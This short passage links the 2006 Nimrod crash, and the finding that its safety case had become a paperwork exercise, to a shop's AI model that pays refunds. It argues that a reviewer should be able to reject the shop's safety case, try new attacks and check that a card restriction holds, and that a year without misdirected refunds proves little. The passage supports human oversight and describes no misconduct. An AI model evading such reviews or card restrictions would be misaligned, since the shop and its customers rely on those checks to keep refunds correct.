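In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in its design. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. They relied on that record instead of examining the fuel and hot-air systems.

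The shop could make the same mistake after a year without a misdirected refund. A reviewer should therefore be able to reject the safety case, choose new attacks, and inspect the payment service directly. If the shop cannot show that the card restriction works, the reviewer should not accept a clean year as grounds for letting the assistant pay refunds unattended.
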